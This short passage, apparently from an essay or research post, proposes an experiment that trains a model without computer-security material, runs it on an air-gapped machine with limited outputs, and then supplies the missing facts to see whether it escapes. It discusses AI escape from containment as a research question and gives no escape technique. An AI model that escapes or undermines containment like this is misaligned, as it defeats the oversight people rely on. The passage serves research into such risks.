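A more relevant experiment would train a model without material on computer security, then run it on an air-gapped machine with a fixed limit on its outputs. If the model didn't escape, the reason might be that it lacked the necessary information or that it lacked the skill. Researchers could test which by giving the same model the missing facts on an equally secure machine and seeing whether it then escaped.
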